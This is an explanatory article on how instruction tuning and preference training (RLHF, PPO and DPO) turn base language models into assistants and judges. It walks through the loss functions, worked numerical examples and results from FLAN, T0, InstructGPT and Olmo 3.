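# How Instruction Tuning and Preference Training Make Language Models Follow Instructions and Judge Responses

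## Pretrained models, assistants and judges

Instruction tuning and preference training turn a language model into an assistant. Both follow pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, while an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers questions and carries out requests. Researchers and companies now also use assistants as judges to grade other models' answers. How far to trust those grades depends partly on what each kind of training contributes.

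### Tokens and probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as a series of tokens. Anthropic's *Tokens and embeddings* defines a token as a chunk of text with a numerical ID. OpenAI estimates that a token of English text is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Tokens don't correspond exactly to words. In the tokenizer that John D. Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* examines, "trumpet" in the middle of a sentence is one token, while "flugelhorn" is four. The word "world" has one ID after a space and a different one when it starts a sentence with a capital letter.

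The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce a whole passage. In pretraining, engineers run the model on existing text and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the token that really came next. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, from web pages, books, code and documents. The result is a base model.

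The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For a prompt x and a continuation y of T tokens, the log-probability is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and the full stop after it a probability of 0.8. Together they have a probability of 0.4, and their log-probabilities, about −0.693 and −0.223, add up to −0.916. A log-probability closer to zero means the text is more likely. Longer passages score lower simply because every token adds another negative number, so a fair comparison of two answers has to account for their length.

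A researcher can compute this number for text the model didn't generate. To find which of two answers a model assigns a higher probability, the researcher feeds in the question with each answer and compares the two sums. This is particularly useful with base models, which often go off topic when they generate their own answers.

### One request, two models

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained further to follow instructions. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, illustrated the difference for journalists with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. According to Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022), GPT-3 might well respond with similar requests, such as to explain climate change to a six-year-old or to explain the big bang. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022),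 Leike describes a different failure, in which GPT-3 sets out theories of gravity and relativity. InstructGPT's reply began, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

The list of further requests is what next-token prediction should be expected to produce. A sentence asking someone to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old could come from a worksheet or a collection of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. If the model assigns that kind of line a higher probability than an explanation, it will usually produce the list. After a second exercise, a third becomes even more likely. Nothing in pretraining marks a request as something to act on. In its glossary for developers, Anthropic describes pretrained models as "not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions".

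Leike was giving examples to the press, and the two versions differ, so they illustrate the kind of failure but are weak evidence of how often it happened. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints an actual output from a much stronger base model, Llama 3.1 405B. The prompt was the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continued with George W. Bush, so it had learned the fact, but it then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms in two sentences and stopped.

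Users of early base models got around this with few-shot prompts, which place a few worked examples before the new question. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, an early experiment with the model, opened every session with a question-and-answer prompt whose first question was about life expectancy in the United States. After such a prompt, the most likely text to follow a new question is an answer. The prompt changes the document the model is continuing but leaves its parameters unchanged.

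Such prompting did not close the gap with InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the contractors who rated outputs still preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3 was given an extra passage in its prompt to put it into an "instruction-following mode". OpenAI nonetheless suggested thinking of the new training as something that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone.

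### Chat templates

An assistant still predicts the next token, but its training has included many conversations in one fixed format, the chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends and who sent it.

Lambert's example has a system message, which holds standing instructions from whoever set up the assistant, telling the model to talk like a pirate. The user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template joins these messages into a single sequence of tokens. Each message has an opening marker, a label ("system" or "user"), its text and a closing marker. The sequence ends with an opening marker labeled "assistant". In the conversations the model trained on, a reply and then a closing marker always followed this point, so a reply is now the most likely continuation. When the model produces the closing marker, the software stops. In a longer conversation,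 the software adds each new message to the end and passes the whole text through the model again.

These markers are special tokens, and each family of models has its own set. A base model may have had little or no training on them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B, a small assistant, with its base model. The base model produced "token-level gibberish" when questions were wrapped in the chat template, so they gave it plain text with a sentence asking it to answer the question, and kept the template for the assistant. They took this failure as a sign that the chat format is a product of post-training, the steps after pretraining that turn a model into an assistant.

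That methodological note concerns one model with 1.7 billion parameters and doesn't show that every base model fails as badly. Lambert remarks that newer base models are becoming more flexible as the mixture of training data improves. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, the web version of a chapter by Lambert, describes a milder case in a training exercise on the base model of OLMo 2 1B. Before tuning, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps of instruction tuning, it answers the same prompts briefly and stops where it should.

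The template also makes it hard to compare a base model with an assistant fairly. Using it for both handicaps the base model, and using it only for the assistant means the models differ in prompt as well as training. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge that their own comparison has the second problem. They suggest that a few-shot prompt in a matching format would be cleaner, though they did not run one. The same difficulty affects any test of whether a base model can judge.

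### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between answers, through either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) follows, which rewards the model when its output passes an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Lambert describes this order for Tülu 3 and notes exceptions. DeepSeek R1 had a second round of supervised tuning after its main reinforcement learning, and several recent models were made by training a set of specialists and combining them at the end.

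Engineers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and some developers publish them. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the public series for OLMo 2 1B, which runs from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints to the finished assistant. If a behavior is missing after SFT but present after DPO, preference training is the likely cause. Nobody outside the company can make that comparison if only the finished assistant is public. *Olmo 3* (2025), whose developers released every stage along with the training data, notes that a competing model, Qwen 3 32B, has no public base version. Evidence about single stages therefore relies heavily on a few open families, whose models are mostly much smaller than the leading commercial assistants.

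### Language models as judges

People strongly preferred the new assistants to the base models underneath, but standard benchmarks, which mostly use questions with short, checkable answers, barely distinguished the two. Having people rate open-ended answers works, but it is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied using a strong model such as GPT-4 as the rater instead. A large language model (LLM) judge can pick the better of two answers to a question or score a single answer. In either case, the prompt may include a correct solution for reference.

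One of their illustrations compares the base model LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, an assistant they had made from it. The user first asked what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA gave nearly the same phrase about increasing the money supply three times. Vicuna wrote short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's response, calling it "relevant and accurate".

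GPT-4 picked the better answer, Vicuna's, as most readers probably would, but it was wrong to praise that answer's accuracy. Vicuna's paragraph on interest rates says that mortgages and car loans may become more expensive when the central bank's purchases raise demand for bonds. Such purchases normally push interest rates down.

Zheng and colleagues justified using such models in place of people this way: "Because these models are often trained with RLHF, they already exhibit strong human alignment." They also tested the judges against human votes, and GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. Their reason is still worth examining because it is a claim about where the ability to judge comes from.

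In OpenAI's published training method for InstructGPT, people compared answers and a separate reward model learned to predict their choices. The assistant then learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly, but this stage never trained it to compare two finished answers. Learning to write what people like may well give it some skill at judging, but that has to be shown. The argument also treats three questions as one, though they can have different answers for the same model.

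A judging prompt is a fairly long instruction with a question, two answers and rules for stating the verdict. A base model might continue it by writing a third answer, for the same reason that GPT-3 might extend a list of requests. The researcher would then have no verdict, but the model might still be able to tell the answers apart. Comparing the log-probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token can sometimes reveal a preference that the model would never have written out.

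A judge needs knowledge and reasoning to tell better answers from worse. Noticing the mistake about interest rates takes some economics, and a judge can follow its instructions perfectly without knowing any. Agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge can tell which answer is better, because a human rater in a hurry could easily miss the same mistake.

*Does the judge's standard match people's?* When two answers are both correct but one is longer, warmer or more cautious, the verdict depends on what the judge favors. The argument that RLHF makes a model a good judge is most plausible here, because RLHF trains on human choices, but those choices come from particular people. OpenAI wrote that its procedure fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of its labelers and of the researchers who instructed them, and that this did not guarantee a fit with any broader group. Lambert notes in the lecture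 that much of the feedback in what is still called RLHF now comes from AI models. An assistant trained on another model's comparisons may learn that model's standard closely, but it will match people's standards only as well as the other model did.

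## Supervised training on instructions and answers

Instruction tuning trains a model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on requests paired with good answers. Apart from the choice of base model, the main decisions are which tasks the examples cover and who writes the answers.

### From a pair to a parameter update

Engineers first collect pairs of instructions and answers and use the chat template to turn each pair into a single sequence of tokens. The model processes the whole sequence and, at every position, assigns a probability to the actual next token. Each prediction is based on the reference answer up to that point, not on text the model generated, a practice called teacher forcing.

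Pretraining counts the model's error on every token. In instruction tuning, engineers usually leave out the tokens of the prompt, because they want the model to learn to write answers and not to predict what users type. This is prompt masking. With it, the quantity that training minimizes, the loss, takes a form equivalent to the one that Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) give in *How Far Can Camels Go?*:

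$$L = -\sum_{j} m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, t_j is the token at position j, and m_j is 1 if t_j is in the answer and 0 if it is in the prompt. The loss is therefore the negative log-probability of the answer.

Suppose the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. Their negative logarithms are about 0.693, 1.609 and 0.223, which sum to a loss of about 2.53. The prompt adds nothing to the loss, however badly the model predicted it. The middle token contributes almost two-thirds of the total, and the update affects that token most. If training raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to about 1.43 and the probability of the whole answer rises from 0.08 to 0.24.

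The marker that closes the answer counts as one of its tokens, so training also teaches the model where to stop.

Lambert describes two common ways to train on conversations with several turns. Engineers either count only the assistant's last reply in the loss, or count every assistant reply and mask only the user's turns. Instruction tuning also uses smaller updates than pretraining, because the datasets are small and the model is already capable. The OLMo 2 developers lowered the peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning.

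Prompt masking is conventional but isn't always the best choice. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) trained models on the tokens of both the instruction and the answer and compared the results across seven datasets. Including the instruction helped most when instructions were long and answers short, or when there were few examples. On three datasets examined more closely, these models fitted their training answers less well but unseen answers better, which suggests that the extra tokens kept them from memorizing a small set of replies.

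### Does the training carry over to new tasks?

The case for instruction tuning depends on whether a model trained on examples of some tasks, such as translation, also gets better at tasks missing from those examples. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* with FLAN, an instruction-tuned version of a Google base model with 137 billion parameters.

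"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" sorted 62 existing research datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset, the researchers wrote ten templates that phrased the task as an instruction. Up to three of these reversed the task, for example by asking for a movie review instead of asking whether a review was positive. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 250 million tokens in total. This is about one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the pretraining data.

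For each cluster they tested the model on, the researchers trained a separate copy on the other clusters. The copy tested on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, had not trained on any inference datasets. They also removed paraphrase datasets from its training because the two tasks are so similar. This test is stricter than holding out single datasets, which would let a model train on one inference dataset and be tested on another.

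FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot). It beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets even when GPT-3 was given examples. These counts use the template that did best on a separate development set, so an arbitrary wording should give somewhat lower scores. Because GPT-3 had different pretraining, comparing FLAN with its own base model better isolates the effect of instruction tuning, which improved results on most datasets.

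Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already resembled pretraining. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks, most of which amount to finishing a sentence.

Wei and colleagues then varied the training to find out what mattered:

- **Number of clusters.** They held out three clusters and added the remaining seven one at a time. Average performance on the held-out tasks kept rising, with sentiment analysis the only addition that didn't help, and it had not leveled off at seven.
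- **Model size.** Tuning helped models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on unseen tasks but hurt those of 8 billion and below. The researchers suggested that the training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity.
- **The instructions themselves.** They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation, and another with only the name of the task and dataset in front. Both did much worse on unseen tasks than FLAN.

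The last result matters most because it rules out the explanation that practice on many tasks is enough by itself. The comparison with the version trained on bare inputs is somewhat unfair, because its training included no instructions and the test did. But the version trained with dataset names also did worse, even when the researchers tested it with the kind of label used in its training.

The finding on model size did not apply to all models. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a model called T0 in much the same way and found gains at 3 billion parameters. Their main model, at 11 billion, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. They point to two differences from FLAN. T0 started from T5, a model trained to fill in gaps in text before it was trained to continue text, and its prompts were more varied.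 The team collected prompts from 36 contributors in the research community. One prompt presents the user as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two questions.

T0's main addition was varied prompt wording. Training on more prompts per dataset raised the median score on unseen tasks and generally narrowed the spread between wordings. GPT-3 was more sensitive to wording. On one inference dataset, it scored 58.8% with a wording from its own paper, but its median across nine other wordings was 53%, close to guessing. Instructions hurt T0 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, where its median rose from about 34% to 58% when the researchers removed them.

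Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built a larger and more detailed dataset in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. With 88 contributors, they assembled 1,616 tasks in 55 languages, each with a written definition and examples of correct and incorrect outputs. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, and tested it on 119 unseen English tasks, with a definition and two correct examples in the prompt. It scored 62.0 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, scored 52.1, and GPT-3 scored 45.0. T0 scored 32.3, only slightly above the 30.2 of the T5 model without instruction tuning. Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspect that their instructions were too different from the prompts T0 was trained on. If so, what a model learns about following instructions depends partly on the style of instruction in its data.

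They also found that performance rose steadily as they multiplied the number of tasks, but that using more than about 64 examples per task didn't help. A smaller T5 model trained on 757 tasks did about as well as a 3-billion-parameter one trained on 128.

Google then applied the approach to its largest language models. According to the catalog *Transformer models* (2023), Flan-PaLM used 1,836 tasks and models of up to 540 billion parameters, and improved results by 9.4% on average. It also added chain-of-thought data, which consists of answers that give the reasoning before the conclusion.

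For classification tasks, FLAN's prompts ended with a list of the permitted answers. A prompt that asks which of two responses is better also has a short list of permitted answers. FLAN's success on unseen classification tasks therefore makes it plausible that instruction tuning alone can teach a model to return a verdict in the requested form, though it doesn't show that the verdict would be good.

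### Who writes the answers

The answers in FLAN and its successors came from academic datasets, and most were as short as a label, a phrase or a translated sentence. People who use an assistant want explanations, drafts and advice. One remedy is to pay people to write answers of this kind, as OpenAI did in the supervised stage of InstructGPT. Public collections followed, including Dolly, with about 15,000 human-written examples, and Open Assistant, with about 35,000 in the version that Wang, Ivison and colleagues used.

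*Self-Instruct* (2022) notes that writing such data is hard because people need creativity to invent new tasks and expertise to solve them. It proposes having a pretrained model do both. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes the method as starting with 175 handwritten instructions. The model proposes more, and software discards poor or repetitive ones. The model also writes the outputs, and the filtered pairs become its instruction-tuning data.

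Alpaca used the same procedure but took its answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003. Vicuna, whose answer GPT-4 judged better than LLaMA-13B's in the example about bond purchases, was trained on conversations that users had shared on a website called ShareGPT. Both the requests and the answers in those conversations came from people's use of a commercial assistant.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues compared these sources by tuning the same base model, LLaMA 13B, on each. They tested the tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM, which contains grade-school mathematics problems. For 805 open-ended requests, they also had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those from Text-Davinci-003. They used a reproduction of the ShareGPT data because Vicuna's developers never released their exact set.

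| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Examples | MMLU | GSM | Wins according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | – |
| Flan V2 | Academic datasets | 100,000 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2% |
| Dolly | People | 15,011 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 13.7% |
| Open Assistant | People | 34,795 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, a base model | 82,439 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 5.0% |
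| Alpaca | Text-Davinci-003 | 52,002 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | Various models | 168,864 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5% |

The academic data gave the best MMLU score but the worst results when GPT-4 was the judge. Answers in the ShareGPT data are on average more than eleven times as long as those in Flan V2, and the researchers found that GPT-4's preferences closely followed the number of different tokens a model produced. Tuning on the low-quality answers in Self-Instruct, which came from GPT-3 without post-training, made LLaMA worse on both benchmarks.

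### What a model picks up by imitation

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that training small open models on cheap data from ChatGPT largely failed to close the gap between them, despite earlier hopes that it would. The tuned models wrote fluent, confident and well-organized answers that human raters liked, but the answers were less factual than ChatGPT's. Training on a broad sample of ChatGPT's outputs did not improve scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and sometimes lowered them. Adding more of this data did make the models' style more similar to ChatGPT's, and imitating ChatGPT also made the models less toxic.

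The two Alpaca rows fit this account well. Their datasets have the same number of examples and nearly identical prompt lengths, and differ mainly in which model wrote the answers. With GPT-4's answers, the share of wins nearly tripled while MMLU rose by less than two points. ShareGPT seems to fit less well, since it raised MMLU by seven points and nearly doubled the GSM score. At least some of the MMLU gain probably came from practice at answering questions rather than from ChatGPT's knowledge, because Flan V2 raised MMLU by more without any stronger model's answers. The gain in mathematics is harder to reconcile with this account.

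Later work found much larger gains in mathematics. *Olmo 3* reports results for OpenThinker3-7B, whose developers used only supervised training on long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. It scored 94.5 on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and 67.7 on the 2024 AIME, a difficult contest for high-school students. The Qwen 2.5 assistant of the same size scored 71.0 and 11.3. OpenThinker3 did slightly worse than the Qwen assistant on PopQA, a test of factual recall (18.0 against 21.5), and much worse at following precise instructions (51.7 against 73.4).

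Imitation can therefore transfer more than style, depending on what the answers contain. A worked solution shows a method that also applies to other problems, whereas an answer about one obscure fact does not help with another. This explanation is an inference from the scores, and another explanation in the same source is in some tension with it. The Olmo 3 developers believe the small Qwen 3 models have stronger factual knowledge mainly because they were trained on outputs from Qwen's largest model, but they did not test this.

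An assistant can learn from a few thousand examples to write answers that look good, and human raters had trouble telling whether the imitation models' answers actually were good. This is a problem for any judge of answers, human or machine.

### A current recipe

The instruction-tuning set for Olmo 3 Instruct, an ordinary assistant that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, has 2,152,112 prompts. Lambert's rule of thumb is that about a million prompts are enough for an excellent result, and that returns diminish quickly beyond that.

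Chat and precise instruction following account for about 446,000 prompts, of which 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of users' real conversations with chatbots. About 329,000 prompts cover coding and 270,000 cover mathematics. Another 311,000 are reasoning problems with checkable answers, 228,000 teach the use of tools such as web search, and 110,000 concern safety. Nearly 90,000 prompts, about 4% of the mixture, come from FLAN, the 2021 collection of academic tasks, and only about 7,000 come from Open Assistant. The developers replaced answers written by older models such as GPT-3.5 with answers from GPT-4.1.

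The developers trained Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, on a separate set of about 2.27 million examples. The answers in this set come mostly from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For many programming problems, the developers drew up to 16 solutions from QwQ-32B and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. This goes beyond imitating QwQ-32B, because it leaves out the solutions that failed. The developers also removed unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition and mentions of other companies' models.

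They chose the proportions by experiment. Starting from 100,000 mixed examples, they added up to 100,000 of one kind at a time, trained a model on each combination and compared the scores. One of the tests was IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions such as length limits. Extra instruction-following data raised the IFEval score from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. Adding WildChat raised the score on open-ended chat from 5.8 to 19.2 but slightly lowered the IFEval score. No single kind of data improved every score, as Wang, Ivison and colleagues had also found two years earlier.

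To make Olmo 3 Instruct, its developers tune the base model first on the reasoning data and then on the Instruct set, because this order raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter test model from 44.5 to 47.8. In April 2026, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reused the Instruct set unchanged for a model with a different architecture.

In the published checkpoints, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 81.7 on IFEval after supervised training, and all later training added only about four points. Later training raised its MATH score more, from 65.1 to 87.3. Its score on open-ended chat, where another model judges the answers, rose from 21.8 to 40.9, and the whole gain came from preference training.

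### Good answers without bad ones

Most requests have many acceptable answers, but the loss depends only on the probability of the one in the data. In the earlier example, the middle token had a probability of 0.2. Suppose the model gave 0.3 to an equally good synonym and 0.3 to a word that makes the answer false. Raising the reference token's probability means lowering the others. Training pushes the synonym and the error down equally hard, because the size of the push depends on each token's current probability and not on its quality.

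Supervised training can make a model's answers more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers to each prompt from Olmo 3 checkpoints across 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning. Supervised training on the Think data removed 62% of the base model's diversity. After training on the Instruct data, which has a wider range of sources, the loss was 38%. They attribute the difference to the Think data's reliance on only two teacher models. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the Instruct model had already gone through the Think stage and the datasets differ in other ways. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers.

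Simply showing the model bad answers does not solve the problem. Super-NaturalInstructions included incorrect outputs for its tasks, but these appeared only in the prompt, so the loss did not train the model to avoid them. Adding two of them to the prompt left a 3-billion-parameter model's score unchanged at 54.3. Adding explanations of the examples as well lowered it to 52.6.

The Olmo 3 developers ran into the same limit with far better data. Their Think model performed worse after they continued its supervised training on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a strong model. It improved when they instead paired Qwen3's responses with deliberately worse ones and trained Think to prefer the better response in each pair.

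## Training on human preferences

Preference training uses pairs of answers, so every example includes a better answer to copy and a worse one to avoid. Choices between answers are often easier to collect than well-written answers. Lambert (2026) notes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that people can pick the better of two attempts at a backflip but would struggle to write a formula that scores them. Researchers first used such choices to train simulated robots and game-playing programs, and extended the method to language models in 2019.

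### From choices to scores

The original method, RLHF, needs a number for each answer, and a reward model supplies it. People only choose between answers, so engineers need a rule that connects choices to numbers. A popular one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

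$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here y_w is the answer the person preferred, y_l is the one the person rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice the person actually made:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

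Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the probability of the person's choice is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the same scores would give a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. The update is also stronger when the scores are in the wrong order, in this case almost three times as strong.

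The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing answers to one prompt doesn't settle how their scores relate to those for another prompt. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by shifting all scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

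The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that each answer has one score for everybody. If 73 of 100 people prefer the first answer, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is about 1, whether 73 people firmly prefer it or all 100 are unsure. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, so the reward model averaged over frequent disagreement.

To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took an instruction-tuned language model, removed the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the model to output a single number. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the assistant had 175 billion, partly because training a larger one could be unstable. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a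 single pass over the data, because the same answers appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together prevented this.

A model can make the choices instead of people, and the calculation stays the same. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares answers using written principles.

### Maximizing reward without going too far

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared. If training pursued the score alone, the assistant could drift toward strange text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the checkpoint after instruction tuning:

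$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The model in training is π, the reference model is π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far π has moved. It is the average difference between an answer's log-probability under π and under π_ref, taken over answers that π generates. The penalty also helps keep answers varied.

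This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

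In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × e², or about 0.74, while the first's stays at 0.9. Dividing 0.74 by the sum of the weights, 1.64, gives the second answer a probability of about 0.45. With β at 0.1, the factor e² becomes e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the second answer's probability rises to 0.9996.

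At β = 0.5, the best model still gives the worse answer more than half the time because favoring the better answer any further would increase the penalty more than the reward. Always giving the second answer would yield a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15, for a total of −0.15. Giving it 45% of the time yields an average reward of 0.45 and a penalty of about 0.20, for a total of 0.25. Leaving the reference model unchanged would yield an average reward of 0.10 and no penalty.

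According to this formula, training reweights answers that the reference model could already produce. If the better answer had started with a probability of one in a million, it would reach only about 2% even at β = 0.1. This fits the view that preference training mostly selects among existing abilities, but doesn't prove that view, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, and a large enough reward or a small enough β can make almost any answer likely.

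### Learning by trial with PPO

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real prompt, because there are too many possible answers to add up. OpenAI instead approximated the solution by trial and error, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that acts, which here is the assistant.

In each round, the current model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished answer. The training code subtracts the penalty, which it computes token by token from the log-probabilities of the current model and the reference model. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score at each point in the answer. Training then makes the tokens that led to the result more likely if it exceeds the estimate and less likely if it falls short.

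PPO also limits how much the model learns from one batch, because a few lucky answers could otherwise change it drastically. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20%, in the favored direction, moving it further brings no additional gain.

This setup uses four networks: the assistant, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. The assistant must also generate text throughout training, which is slow.

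### Skipping the reward model with DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both the separate reward model and the trial and error. They took the solution above and rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is still impossible to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the Z terms cancel. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the model in training in place of the ideal one, gives the loss for direct preference optimization. If Δ(y) is an answer's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model, the loss is:

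$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The two-answer example confirms the algebra. At β = 0.5, the second answer's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.451, a change in log-probability of about 1.51, and the first answer's fell from 0.9 to 0.549, a change of about −0.49. The difference between these changes is 2, and multiplying it by β gives 1, which equals the gap between the original rewards. If a person chose the second answer, the loss would again be 0.31.

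DPO starts with a model identical to the reference model, so Δ is 0 for both answers, the predicted probability of every choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, and pairs the model still orders wrongly get more weight. A simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The DPO loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer's probability halves while the rejected answer's falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the loss still goes down, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that preferred answers have become more likely.

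The paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". After preference training, β times the change in an answer's log-probability works as a score for that answer. Computing it requires both the trained model and its reference model. This score is also different from the verdict the same model would write if asked which of two answers was better, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that they agree.

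Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, GPT-2-large continued movie reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached higher rewards than PPO for the same distance from the reference model, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output better than human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The evidence from dialogue is weaker because the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their own training. As a stand-in for PPO, they generated 128 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, and DPO did about as well as this method.

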